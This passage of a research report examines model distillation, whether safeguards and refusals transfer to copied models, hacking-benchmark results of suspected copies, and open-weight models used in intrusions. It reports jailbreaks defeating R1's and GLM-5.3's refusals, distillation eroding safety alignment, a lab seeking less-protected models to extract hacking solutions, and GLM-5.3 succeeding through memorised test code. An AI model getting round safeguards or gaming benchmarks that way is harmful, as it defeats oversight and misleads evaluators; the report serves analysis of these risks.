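Far fewer examples can be enough. In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained another 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on just 1,000 questions with reasoning traces from Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking. The training took 26 minutes on 16 Nvidia H100 chips. The student's AIME score rose from 8 correct answers out of 30 to 15. When the researchers also made it keep reasoning each time it would have stopped, it got 17 right, one fewer than Gemini. Chance can greatly affect scores on a 30-question test, but the student also improved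 from 84.0% to 92.6% on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems.

The copier must collect many more examples than the 1,000 used for training. Muennighoff and colleagues gathered traces for 59,029 questions and then selected for quality, difficulty and variety, so they made about 59 requests for every example they kept. A random 1,000 from the better-quality traces produced a student that scored only 36.7%. Training on all 59,000 took 394 chip-hours instead of 7, and that student got just one more AIME question right than the one trained on the selected 1,000.

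Only 53.6% of the 1,000 solutions were correct, so a student that improved this much was probably learning a way of working, such as trying an approach, checking it and starting again. Muennighoff and colleagues suspect that the Qwen model had already acquired the ability to reason in pretraining and that their examples merely activated it. This fits the 2023 view that ability comes mainly from pretraining, but it leads to the opposite conclusion about copying, that a small number of good examples can be very valuable if the base model is strong enough.

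In a study mainly about defences, Jiang tested how much the worked steps matter. Jiang trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, the student, on a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model's answers to 10,000 prompts. The student scored 67.8% on MATH-500 when the answers included their working and 31.4% when Jiang removed it. Part of the difference may be that training on bare answers taught the student to skip its own working. Removing the explanations did not hurt the student's programming, presumably because a finished program already shows how it solves the problem. Both models came from the same family, which may have made the copying easier.

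| Teacher | Student | Examples | Benchmark | Score to compare with | Score after distillation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | Qwen, 32 billion parameters | 800,000 | AIME 2024 | 47.0% (reinforcement learning, no teacher) | 72.6% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | Qwen, 32 billion | 1,000 | AIME 2024 | 26.7% (before training) | 50.0% |
| Qwen, 14 billion | Qwen, 7 billion | 10,000 | MATH-500 | 31.4% (answers without working) | 67.8% |

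Only the Gemini experiment gives a gain as Dai and Dong define it. The other two comparisons measure narrower effects, namely the advantage over reinforcement learning and the value of the worked steps.

All these scores come from problems with short answers that a computer can check. The 2026 campaigns largely targeted long agentic tasks. Anthropic says it found significant gains on these tasks too in its own research, using fewer exchanges than the campaigns collected, but it has not published any scores.

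### What depends on the student

The same 800,000 examples produced very different students:

| Model | AIME 2024 | GPQA Diamond (science) | LiveCodeBench (programming) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, 1.5 billion parameters | 28.9% | 33.8% | 16.9% |
| Qwen, 7 billion | 55.5% | 49.1% | 37.6% |
| Llama, 8 billion | 50.4% | 49.0% | 39.6% |
| Qwen, 14 billion | 69.7% | 59.1% | 53.1% |
| Qwen, 32 billion | 72.6% | 62.1% | 57.2% |
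| Llama, 70 billion | 70.0% | 65.2% | 57.5% |
| R1 (the teacher), 671 billion | 79.8% | 71.5% | 65.9% |

Size matters most among the smallest students. The smallest one kept more than a third of R1's mathematics score, and its 28.9% beat GPT-4o's 9.3%. But it scored only 33.8% on GPQA, a multiple-choice test of doctoral-level science on which guessing would score about 25%, which suggests that little of R1's scientific ability transferred. A copier can use a small student as a cheap model for one kind of problem, but needs a large one to rival the teacher across many kinds.

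Above about 14 billion parameters, the choice of base model matters as much as its size. The 70-billion-parameter Llama student is more than twice as large as the biggest Qwen student, but it did slightly worse in mathematics and about equally well in programming. The most likely reason is that Qwen's pretraining prepared it better for mathematics.

Pretraining also makes it hard to tell what a student model had learned before the copying began. Guo and colleagues write that the web pages used to pretrain DeepSeek's base model contained a significant number of answers generated by OpenAI's models, and that the model may have acquired knowledge from them indirectly. They say they did not include such answers on purpose. Any developer who trains on recent web pages will have the same problem, which makes it harder to distinguish a model deliberately trained to copy another from one that picked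 up the other's answers from the web.

Distillation itself can take little computing power. Training the 1,000-example student took 7 chip-hours, starting from a base model that Alibaba had already pretrained and released for free. Running the student costs more, because it copies the length of its teacher's reasoning as well as the method. On a set of 2024 mathematics competitions, R1 wrote an average of 8,793 tokens of reasoning per problem, while GPT-4o's full answers averaged 711 tokens. A company that serves millions of customers pays for those extra tokens on every request.

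Distillation can bring a laboratory close to a competitor cheaply, but it does not provide the means to overtake it. The DeepSeek team expected further reinforcement learning to improve its distilled students substantially. However, it also expected that advances beyond the existing frontier would need stronger base models and larger-scale reinforcement learning, both of which take a lot of computing power.

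### Safeguards inside a model and around it

When a developer trains a model to refuse certain requests, that behavior becomes part of the model's weights. It appears in the model's answers, so a student model trained on those answers can in principle learn it. The provider also runs protections outside the model. Separate programs called classifiers scan requests and answers and block some of them, other systems monitor accounts for suspicious patterns, and staff ban the worst offenders. A copier may notice which requests a classifier blocked, but the student model will have none of these protections.

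DeepSeek's own safety tests show how much difference the outer protections can make. The team tested its models with and without an external "risk control system", using 1,120 risky questions, half in Chinese and half in English. It then combined questions from this set with 2,232 jailbreak templates, which are wordings designed to make a model answer questions it would normally refuse.

| Model | Unsafe answers, plain questions | Unsafe answers, with jailbreaks |
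|---|---|---|
| R1 alone | 25.2% | 85.9% |
| R1 with risk control | 8.5% | 4.3% |
| V3 alone | 17.6% | 36.4% |
| V3 with risk control | 5.3% | 2.3% |
| GPT-4o (May 2024) | 22.0% | 30.4% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 10.7% | 26.2% |

Anyone who downloads R1 gets the model in the top row. R1's own refusals mostly failed under jailbreaks, and the low rate in the second row came from the outer system, which caused R1 to reject 87.3% of those requests outright. The researchers counted these blocks as rejections, a category between safe and unsafe answers. A later version of GPT-4o graded the answers, so the comparison with the American models is rougher. But the two versions of R1 differ only in the outer system, which distillation would not transfer.

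### Whether refusals pass to the student

Jahan and Sun (2025), in *Black-Box Behavioral Distillation Breaks Safety Alignment in Medical LLMs*, tested whether a student model trained only on harmless answers would learn its teacher's refusals. The teacher was Meditron-7B, a medical model with 7 billion parameters. They sent it 48,000 questions from public medical datasets, picked 25,000 of the exchanges at random, and trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on them by adjusting a small set of added weights. They estimated the cost at about 12 dollars.

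They then gave all three models 50 harmful medical requests they had written, in ten categories such as drug misuse and forged credentials. An automatic classifier, Llama Guard, labeled each answer safe or unsafe. A second test used 5,000 requests that another language model had generated by rewording harmful ones.

| Model | Answered instead of refusing (50 requests) | Unsafe answers (50 requests) | Unsafe answers (5,000 requests) |
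|---|---|---|---|
| Meditron (teacher) | 14% | 66% | 48.9% |
| Llama 3 before training | 78% | 46% | 47.7% |
| Llama 3 after training (student) | 94% | 86% | 65.3% |

The student became less safe than both its teacher and the untrained Llama, and the differences are unlikely to be due to chance. The student and teacher were rated differently on 10 of the 50 requests, and the student's answer was the unsafe one in all 10. The student and the untrained Llama were rated differently on 22 requests, and the student's answer was the unsafe one in 21. More training data did not make the student safer. A student trained on 5,000 exchanges gave unsafe answers to 76% of the requests, and one trained on 10,000 gave unsafe answers to 86%.

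The figures for Meditron are harder to believe. By these figures, it gave a real answer to only 7 of the 50 requests, but the classifier found 33 of its replies unsafe. At least 26 replies must have counted as both refusals and unsafe answers, so one of the two measures is unreliable, at least for this model. A teacher that fails two thirds of a safety test is also a poor example of a well-protected model.

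The student also probably did not copy Meditron very closely. On one standard measure of similarity in meaning, the untrained Llama's answers were closer to Meditron's (0.50) than the student's were (0.42), though on another the student's were slightly closer. Jahan and Sun cite a similarity of 0.54 between student and teacher in their discussion, but in their results that figure is for the student and the untrained Llama. They may have measured the effect of any narrow training on a model's refusals. To separate this from the effect of copying, they would need to train the same Llama on medical answers written by people and see whether it became just as unsafe. A copier may not care about the distinction, since the refusals weaken either way.

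The study is good evidence that harmless data can produce a harmful student, but the 86% figure comes from one small medical model and does not show how many refusals a large commercial copy would lose. Before it was trained as a student, the Llama model refused only 22% of the harmful requests, so it had few refusals to lose. A laboratory that distils Claude or GPT starts with a much larger model, usually trains all of its weights, and may add safety training afterwards.

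In other experiments, refusals did carry over. As Gudibande and colleagues trained their student models on more of ChatGPT's answers, the models produced less toxic text because they learned to decline requests much as ChatGPT did. The two results are compatible because the ChatGPT conversations that people share include some refusals, while medical exam questions rarely lead the teacher model to refuse. Copiers can also remove refusals when they clean the data.

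*"Yes, My LoRD." Guiding Language Model Extraction with Locality Reinforced Distillation* (Liang, Ye and colleagues, 2024) describes a method meant to copy a model's alignment, the training that makes it follow its developer's preferences. The copy writes two answers to a question and is trained a little towards the original model's answer. The program then checks which of the copy's two answers has become more probable as a result, and trains the copy further to favour that answer over the other. Developers train models on human preferences in a similar way, but with a human judge in place of the original model's answer.

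Liang and colleagues used the method to train a model with 8 billion parameters to copy a commercial one with 175 billion. Within a chosen subject, the copy scored within about 3 percentage points of the original on tasks such as translation and question answering. They also tested two alignment tasks and concluded that this kind of extraction threatens commercial models too. Alignment includes tone and helpfulness as well as refusals, so a model that copies it successfully may not keep every safeguard.

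Their theory makes the stronger prediction that if training succeeded perfectly on enough examples, the student would give every answer, including refusals, with the same probability as the teacher, whichever method the copier used. But nobody can collect enough examples, because a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows about 10⁴⁵ different ten-token questions. In practice, the student learns how the teacher answers the questions the copier chose to ask, and a copier who wants a coding assistant has no reason to ask a million dangerous ones.

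A developer that copies a model can also add its own safeguards. The US agencies accuse DeepSeek of distilling American models, yet its V3 model gave fewer unsafe answers than GPT-4o on plain questions, even without the risk control system DeepSeek runs around its own service. Knowing that a model was copied is therefore not enough to judge how safe it is. Publishing the weights creates a separate problem because others can then train the model further, which Guo and colleagues acknowledge could compromise its built-in protections.

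When an unauthorised laboratory distils Claude, the copy does not inherit Anthropic's classifiers, monitoring or bans. It can inherit Claude's refusals if the laboratory collects them and keeps them in the training data, though a laboratory looking for skills will usually have little reason to do either. Anthropic's statement that Claude's safeguards do not transfer is therefore too broad, because it does not allow for refusals.

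### Dangerous skills from ordinary exchanges

Anthropic also reports from its own research that a model distilled from a frontier model can help someone achieve dangerous capabilities in biology or hacking, even when the collected exchanges contain little about either subject. If so, a provider that refused every dangerous question could still pass on some of the ability to answer them.

A plausible explanation is that a base model gains knowledge in pretraining from biology textbooks, software manuals and public reports of security flaws, but may be bad at using it in tasks with many steps. Copied reasoning traces could teach it to plan, test a guess and abandon a failed approach, skills that are as useful for finding a flaw in a program as for solving an equation.

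Some open research suggests the same thing. The student model trained on 1,000 examples, mostly mathematics with some science, improved from 49.0% to 56.6% on GPQA's biology, chemistry and physics questions. The DeepSeek team was surprised to find that R1, which had learned to reason at length, also did better than V3 in the social sciences and humanities. The team also warned that stronger reasoning made R1's harmful plans more workable when someone got past its refusals.

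The explanation is more convincing for hacking than for biology. Many of the copied exchanges were about programming, and finding bugs to fix them takes similar skills to finding them to exploit them. Dangerous work in biology also requires materials and laboratory experience, which a student model cannot get from exchanges about software. Better reasoning might still help someone plan such work or interpret a failed experiment.

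Anthropic's September report omits the student model's name, the number of exchanges it trained on, the tests used, and the scores before and after training, so readers cannot calculate the gain. The word "little" is also vague. If only 0.1% of the 151 million exchanges attributed to Alibaba concerned hacking, that would still be 151,000 exchanges, 151 times the number of examples used to train the *s1* student. The missing details matter because Anthropic, though it knows its own experiments best, has a commercial interest in stronger action against copying.

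A convincing test would compare three versions of the same base model: one with no further training, one trained on Claude's answers after researchers had removed everything about hacking and biology, and one trained on the same number of answers from a freely available model. If the version trained on Claude's answers did clearly better on dangerous tasks than the one with no further training, ordinary exchanges would be enough to pass on the ability. If it also beat the third version, the copier would have gained something it could not have got legally for free.

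According to Anthropic, Zhipu's researchers turned public data on security flaws into hacking exercises and tried to get Anthropic's Fable model to solve them. Fable's safeguards spoiled the results, so they switched to Claude Opus 4.6 and another American company's leading model, whose protections they considered weaker. This suggests that general reasoning traces had not taught their model all the hacking skill they wanted. Direct examples probably teach more, just as 6,000 targeted questions improved the 2023 student models more than a much larger collection of general conversation did. The teacher's safeguards can therefore still keep the most useful examples from a copier, even though they cannot control what the student does later.

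## How well suspected copies perform in hacking tests

Anthropic has not published scores for the models it distilled from Claude in its own research. The closest evidence of what a copied model could do in an intrusion therefore comes from the models of laboratories accused of copying. DeepSeek, Moonshot and Zhipu publish the weights of leading models, so government institutes and security companies can run them much as an intruder would and compare them with Claude and GPT.

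This evidence is imperfect because a test score reflects everything that went into a model. These laboratories pretrain their own base models and run their own reinforcement learning, and outsiders do not know how much the copied answers added. People have read opposite results as signs of copying. Zhipu's GLM-5.2 did as well as leading American models in a June 2026 test by the security company Graphistry, according to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat*. Graphistry's researchers suggested that the model might be an "illegal distillation" of GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. Zhipu did not respond. A month later, Moonshot's Kimi K3 did much worse than the American models, and The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* also raised distillation as a possible explanation.

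The White House memorandum of April 2026 also said that models distilled without permission do not reproduce the original's full performance. Lebovic (2026) replied in *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled* that this was no longer consistently true, citing the hacking skills of Zhipu's GLM 5.1 as an example. His example suggests that a suspected copy can be good at hacking, but it does not show that copying is the reason.

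### The British study of July 2026

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that has tested models' hacking skills since 2023, made the most detailed comparison. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* covers GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, each of which may have been the most capable open-weight model at hacking when it came out.

AISI gave the models 70 short tasks, each testing a specific skill such as finding a flaw in a program, working out what a compiled program does, attacking a website or breaking encryption. Of these, 18 need a technical background but little knowledge of security, 25 suit someone with one to three years' experience in the field, 19 someone with three to ten, and 8 an expert with more than ten. Each model had five attempts per task and could use up to 2.5 million tokens on each attempt. AISI then converted the average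 success rates into a time lag:

lag = release date of the open model − release date of the closed model with a similar score

GLM-5.2, from June 2026, scored about the same as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, both from February, at all four levels of difficulty, a lag of four months. V4-Pro scored about the same as Opus 4.5, which was five months older. AISI's similar internal tests of open models released between January and September 2025 found a lag of 6 to 10 months. CAISI (2026), the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, also found GLM-5.2 similar to Opus 4.6 in hacking. CAISI rated the model's general ability as about equal to that of GPT-5.2, from December 2025, so GLM-5.2 was about two months closer to the frontier in hacking than overall.

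AISI uses cyber ranges, simulated computer networks with deliberate weaknesses, to test whether a model can carry out an intrusion from start to finish, which short tasks do not show. One range, The Last Ones, imitates a corporate network with about 20 machines in four subnetworks. A full attack takes 32 steps, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. The model starts with access to the network and has to explore it, steal credentials and move from machine to machine. Later, as TechInformed explains, it must compromise the system the company uses to build its software, and finally take the data. The later steps take longer and need more specialist knowledge, so a model that reaches step 16 has done much less than half the work.

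AISI ran each model ten times, with up to 100 million tokens per run. GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled, finishing about level with Opus 4.5, a model nearly seven months older. V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been a leading hacking model even when it was new. AISI's headline figure of 4 to 7 months therefore understates how far V4-Pro lags, since it fits the short tasks but not the long attack. AISI could not tell whether the models stalled because they lacked a particular hacking skill or could not keep a long plan going.

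The open models were much cheaper:

| Open model | Closed model for comparison | Full run on the range (open / closed) | Per task that both always solved (open / closed) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.6 | $46 / $85 | $6.12 / $15.17 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Opus 4.5 | $1.19 / $85 | $0.28 / $12.50 |

These figures use the developers' advertised prices, although AISI ran the open models through other providers. The right-hand column probably leans towards easy tasks, because it includes only those that both models solved every time. A full run costs the same whether or not the model makes progress. Still, one Opus run costs as much as about 71 runs of V4-Pro.

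The models' own safeguards barely slowed the testers, although V4-Pro occasionally refused a task, usually one that involved reverse engineering.

AISI treats the range results as weaker evidence than the short tasks because it has only a few ranges. The simulated networks also had no defenders, no security software and no penalty for setting off an alarm, so a model that stalls at step 11 there might not get as far in a well-run company. But AISI did not tune its setup to get the best out of the open models, and thinks it slightly underestimated them.

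A lag in months is also hard to interpret when progress is uneven. GLM-5.2 matched models from four months earlier, but between those models and GLM-5.2, in April 2026, came Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which were some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had ever seen.

### Kimi K3

AISI and CAISI jointly tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 and published the results as *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* on 23 July 2026, a week after the model's release and shortly before Moonshot published the weights. They used The Last Ones and ExploitBench, a public test from Carnegie Mellon University. ExploitBench gives a model 41 recent flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs the code in web pages, and measures how far it gets towards a working attack on each. The highest level is arbitrary code execution, which lets the attacker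 run any program on the target.

| Model | Average step reached (of 32) | Full attacks completed | ExploitBench score | Flaws with arbitrary code execution (of 41) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 11 | not given | 24% | not given |
| Kimi K3 | 17 | 1 in 10 | 32% | 0 |
| Leading US models | 28.5 | 6 or 7 in 10 | 76% | 20 |

K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench without completing any attacks because the benchmark gives credit for partial progress. The US government says Moonshot distilled Anthropic's Fable to develop K3. If so, K3 did not acquire Fable's ability to complete exploits, perhaps because Fable's safeguards blocked the exchanges K3 would have learned it from.

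For most criminals, the practical gap is smaller than the one in the table. The testers switched off the American models' outer safeguards to measure their full ability, but ordinary customers get those models with the safeguards on. K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of the attacks.

K3's one complete attack also matters more than an average of 17 steps suggests, because an intruder can try repeatedly. If each attempt independently succeeds with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^k. If *p* is 10%, seven attempts give a 52% chance. But one success in ten attempts is very weak evidence for that 10%, and the true rate could plausibly be below 1% or above 40%. Failed attempts on a real network may also alert the owner.

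Running cheaper models repeatedly has only recently become worthwhile. Albert Ziegler, head of AI at the security company XBOW, says in CyberScoop's *AI's 'middle class' has gotten dramatically better at hacking* that an open model would have got lost on a long task half a year earlier, but that by August 2026 cheaper models could overtake a leading one if they had more time. Repetition helps only if the model sometimes succeeds, since a model that lacks a necessary skill will stall at the same place on every attempt.

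### GLM-5.3

Zhipu announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026 and published its weights about two weeks later. CNA's *China's Z.ai says new model nears Anthropic's Mythos 5 in cyber-defence tests* reports the company's own results. In these results, GLM-5.3 slightly beat Anthropic's restricted Mythos 5 at finding flaws, scoring 84.5% to 83.8% on a test called CyberGym. It was clearly worse at turning flaws into attacks, scoring 54.4% on ExploitBench to Mythos 5's 78.0%. In a six-hour test of the same skill, it completed 130 tasks and Mythos 5 completed 247.

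In Anthropic's own tests, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) compares the model with Mythos 5's predecessor, Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had announced in April. GLM-5.3 built complete exploits in 50 of 410 attempts on ExploitBench (12%) and Mythos Preview in 56 (14%), a difference small enough to be chance. These rates are lower than Zhipu's 54.4% because Anthropic counted only finished attacks. On 100 tasks from an internal Anthropic benchmark, GLM-5.3 took full control of the target program in 4%. GLM-5.2 and Opus 4.6 had solved none of them, according to *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026).

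Anthropic's researchers also used GLM-5.3 as an attacker might. Over a day, with less than an hour of one researcher's attention, it found several previously unknown flaws in a browser and combined them into an attack that could read files from a visitor's computer. In another experiment, the smaller GLM-5.3-Flash combined two publicly known flaws into a working exploit in eight hours. This cost $20.40 and took 20 minutes of a person's time. A professional directed both experiments, so they show how much time the models save an expert but not what a beginner could do with them.

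Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic claims popular Chinese AI model has Mythos-class hacking abilities* was sceptical, noting that Anthropic sells closed models and was preparing to list on the stock market, and that GLM-5.3 needs enormous computing power to run at a useful speed. Anthropic's commercial interest carries less weight as an objection because CAISI, which has no products to sell, reached broadly the same view of the model's abilities. The computing power required is an obstacle for a lone criminal who wants to avoid Zhipu's servers, but much less of one for a state agency.

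CAISI called GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model for hacking so far and put it about four months behind the American frontier. CAISI estimated the same lag for GLM-5.2, so its estimates don't show the gap shrinking over the summer. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* finds a longer lag for GLM-5.3, using an index compiled by the research group Epoch AI. The two estimates are based on different sets of tests, and the evidence supports little more precision than a range of four to seven months.

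Irregular, a security research company, tested GLM-5.3 on 13 simulated multi-stage attacks. The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* reports that the model refused none of them and completed three at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an open model. GPT-6 Astra had completed nine out of ten in a similar but not identical test.

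Irregular also found a reason to distrust some of the higher scores. In a separate test, it planted flaws in open-source programs and asked GLM-5.3 to find them. Memorised code contributed to about 80% of the successful runs that Irregular examined, according to Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026). A model that remembers the original program can spot the change without understanding why it is dangerous. Closed models do this too, so memorisation does not necessarily give GLM-5.3 an advantage over them. But any model may do worse on a company's private software than on tests built from public code, such as CyberGym and ExploitBench.

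### Tests from the autumn of 2026

On 9 November, Wired reported on a comparison by Vals, a company that evaluates AI models, between a DeepSeek model and GPT-6 Sol Daybreak, which OpenAI offers only through a restricted programme. Vals built two simulated company networks. In one, the models had to break in through a public website. In the harder one, they had to compromise one company and use it to reach another. Mediafax's *Modelele AI chinezești aproape gratuite rivalizează cu cele americane de top*, a Romanian summary of the Wired story, gives these results:

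| | GPT-6 Sol Daybreak | DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|
| Objectives completed overall | about 81% | 73% |
| Objectives on the harder network (of 31) | 27 | 21 |
| Cost per attempt | $17 to $46 | $2 to $3 |

The DeepSeek model did relatively badly on the longer attack, as V4-Pro had in AISI's study. If the overall figures weight the two networks equally, it must have scored slightly higher than the OpenAI model on the easier network, at about 78% to 75%. The difference may be noise, but the similar scores suggest that restricting the best models does little to stop people from using AI for simple intrusions.

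Another November test, by the Israeli company A Security, favoured the open models more strongly. It used new web applications with planted flaws, which no model could have memorised, and added realistic defences such as firewalls and limits on the number of requests. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash found 93% of the flaws in every run, more than any of the five closed models from Google, xAI and OpenAI, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese AI Models Top Vulnerability Discovery New Test*. It cost $0.81 per confirmed flaw, compared with $9.54 to $31.85 for the closed models. GLM-5.3 and Gemini 3.8 Flash both found 86%. Each application had 14 flaws, so V4.1 Flash led them by about one flaw per application. All the models worked inside A Security's own attack software, which gave them leads and so did some of the planning that open models find hard.

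The best closed models have advanced again. AISI's newest range, Zero Energy, simulates a hardened company network with no planted route for an attacker. In December, Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reported that GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra had solved it in every completed run, and that GPT-6.2 Astra typically took 15.4 hours and cost $168. Nobody was defending the network, and a configuration error gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended. But the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time, even though it had posted the best result on The Last Ones in July, according to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*. Success on The Last Ones is therefore a poor guide to how a model would do against a well-protected network, and an open model could catch up on that range while still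 being far behind on Zero Energy.

### Zhipu's search for hacking data

Anthropic's September account of Zhipu is the only documented link between extraction and hacking skill. Before the release of GLM-5.3, Zhipu's researchers built capture-the-flag challenges, hacking exercises in which the solver breaks into a practice system to recover a hidden piece of text. After giving up on Fable, they turned to Claude Opus 4.6 and another American company's leading model, both of which they judged less protected.

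The other company's model, which Anthropic does not name, solved the challenges, and Opus 4.6 mainly graded its answers. Zhipu could train GLM to imitate the good solutions, and could also train it on the same challenges with reinforcement learning.

Zhipu released GLM-5.2 on 16 June, and Anthropic's count of Zhipu's exchanges covers 17 days in June and July, so the exchanges probably came too late to add much to GLM-5.2 but in time for GLM-5.3. According to Zhipu's model card, *GLM-5.3*, the newer model scored more than twice as high as GLM-5.2 on exploitation benchmarks. The card also states that both models share a base model and that every gain came from post-training, the stage at which a developer would use material from such exchanges.

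Zhipu attributes GLM-5.3's hacking ability to scaled-up post-training and says it "developed faster than we expected". The card describes the ability as emergent, but that can be only part of the explanation, because Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* reports that the company trained GLM-5.3 specifically to find flaws by letting it practise in controlled environments. This training is compatible with Anthropic's account, since a laboratory can first train a model on copied solutions and then let it improve by trial and error. GLM-5.3 also solved some benchmark tasks that Opus 4.6 had failed completely, so it was not just repeating what Opus 4.6 could do.

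Anthropic has not said how many of the 3.4 million exchanges it attributes to Zhipu concerned hacking, or shown that Zhipu trained GLM-5.3 on the results. Its account is good evidence that a laboratory wanted a competitor's help with hacking skills and looked for the least protected model that could provide it. How much the help added to GLM-5.3 is unknown. Fable's safeguards worked as Anthropic intended, but Zhipu went elsewhere, so the protection a developer gets from its own safeguards depends partly on those of its competitors.

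### What developers hold back at release

When Zhipu announced GLM-5.3, it delayed releasing the weights for two weeks to test and strengthen the model's safeguards, but let selected security partners use the model during that time. Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy, told Baptista and Chen of Reuters that, as far as he knew, no Chinese laboratory had publicly given safety as the reason for such a delay before. Zhipu trained the model to refuse malicious tasks and added systems that screen requests and monitor the model's work. It also said that its GLM models had found more than 2,400 security flaws, including some in the Linux kernel, and offered to scan open-source projects for their maintainers.

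Zhipu acknowledged that it could not control how people used or changed the model once the weights were public. In Anthropic's tests, the downloadable model refused openly malicious requests, but simple techniques got past its safeguards 64% to 100% of the time. None of those techniques worked on Claude. Within days of the release, several developers published versions with weakened refusals.

Two weeks is also short compared with the lag between open and closed models, which gave defenders most of their head start. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to selected defenders in April, more than four months before anyone could download GLM-5.3. The defenders used Mythos Preview to find over 10,000 flaws in important software.

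By November some Chinese developers had begun to limit the models themselves. Ding and Anderson reported for Bloomberg that Tencent had reduced the cyber functions of its Hy4 model before releasing it, and that Moonshot had done much the same with Kimi K3.1 Pro. Alibaba has long published the weights of its Qwen models, but it withheld the weights of its latest flagship. Its recent models also have weaker offensive skills and better defensive ones.

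These decisions followed pressure from Beijing. In October, China's Ministry of Commerce proposed banning the export of AI tools that could attack critical national infrastructure or government networks, or threaten military targets. The draft could also restrict the overseas use of any language model the government considers "world-leading". A laboratory cannot publish weights for Chinese users alone, so a strict version of the rule would force it to weaken such a model or keep it closed. Beijing may have motives besides safety. Charles Li, chief analyst at TeamT5, which tracks hacking in the Asia-Pacific region, thinks Beijing increasingly sees these abilities as strategic assets.

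Removing hacking material from the training data makes a model less useful to an intruder. Unlike refusal training, it can't be bypassed by weakening the model's refusals, because the model never learned the skill. Xiaojian Li, founder of the safety company Fangcun AI, called it a good balance between cost and effectiveness, but "not perfect". A model that can still program well has much of what it needs to learn hacking, and anyone with the weights and suitable data can train it further. The new restraint also doesn't affect models that are already public, so people who have downloaded GLM-5.3 or Kimi K3 can keep using them whatever Beijing decides about exports.

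## Cyberattacks carried out with open-weight models

Someone who downloads a model such as GLM-5.3 can run it where no provider can see the requests or cut off access. During 2026, investigators found that open-weight models, mostly DeepSeek's, had been used in many intrusions. But they rarely established where the models were running, and in one well-documented case the intruder was a customer of DeepSeek's own API.

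### What an attacker gains by running a model privately

Attackers can get a capable model in four ways, according to research by the Israeli security company Check Point that Help Net Security's *AI used to help plan the break-in, now it's doing the break-in* (2026) summarises. They can misuse a commercial model, steal somebody else's credentials for one, run an open model themselves, or buy a tool made for criminals. The choice affects who might notice the attack and who could stop it:

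| How the attacker uses the model | Who could see the requests | Who could cut off access | Can the attacker retrain it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-weight model on the attacker's own machines | nobody else | nobody, unless police seize the machines | yes |
| Open-weight model on rented machines | the cloud company, with difficulty | the cloud company | yes |
| Open-weight model through DeepSeek's API or another host's | the host | the host | no |
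| Claude or GPT through a proxy service or stolen key | the developer, under someone else's name | the developer, the proxy service or the key's owner | no |

An attacker who uses DeepSeek's API gets a cheap model with weak refusals, but DeepSeek can see the attacker's requests. This may not worry an attacker in China much, since American investigators cannot easily demand a Chinese company's records.

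Running the model privately also avoids the fees for each request, but those fees are already low. Check Point examined an operation in which AI agents spent about two weeks attacking ten websites that distribute unofficial iPhone apps. The agents used DeepSeek and Kimi models and processed about 36 billion tokens. Check Point estimated the cost at $700 to $1,500, or two to four cents per million tokens, according to Spider's Web's *Program sam szuka otwartych drzwi w internecie* (2026), a Polish account of the research. At that price, few attackers would buy or rent their own servers just to save money, and secrecy is a better reason to do so.

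Criminals seldom seem to retrain open-weight models. The security company ThreatDown (2026) found that criminal models trained from scratch on malicious data were "vanishingly rare". Most of the products on sale were mainstream models with their safeguards bypassed, resold access to an ordinary API, or scams that delivered nothing. An attacker who wants fewer refusals can download a version that someone else has altered. State agencies have more money and expertise for retraining, and would be unlikely to publicize the result.

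### What an attacker still needs

Large models need a lot of memory. At one byte per weight, DeepSeek's R1 takes up about 671 gigabytes, far more than a home computer's graphics chip can hold.

An intrusion in November 2025 shows how an attacker might try to get round this. With a language model's help, the intruder gained administrator rights over a victim's Amazon cloud account in about eight minutes. They then used the account to call models that Amazon hosts, including several versions of Claude and DeepSeek R1, according to @IT's *Amazon S3侵害から「わずか8分」* (2026), which reports an analysis by the security company Sysdig. The intruder also tried five times to start a very large machine with AI chips, but Amazon had none free. The smaller machine they eventually got has 320 gigabytes of chip memory, less than half what R1 would need. HotHardware's *AWS Cloud Breach Achieved Admin Access In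 Record Time* suggests they may have wanted it to run their own models or to resell the capacity.

Attackers also look for other people's AI servers. On Amazon's network of decoy systems, attempts to exploit known flaws in widely used AI software rose from about 680,000 in the first quarter of 2026 to 6.2 million in the third, according to Infobae's *AWS advierte que ataques contra sistemas de IA crecieron 800%* (2026). Attackers can use these servers for their computing capacity, but can also steal the passwords and sensitive data they hold, so the rise does not show how many attackers wanted to run a model.

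A model only produces text, so an attacker also needs a harness, which is software that lets the model run commands and keeps track of the results. Many attackers in the autumn of 2026 used ARTEX, a free program that a Chinese developer had released in July for people to test their own security. It contains no model but, according to iTnews, gives whatever model the user connects a command line, a shared record of discoveries, and a planner that divides an intrusion among several agents. The developer withdrew the code in October because of the misuse, but copies still circulate.

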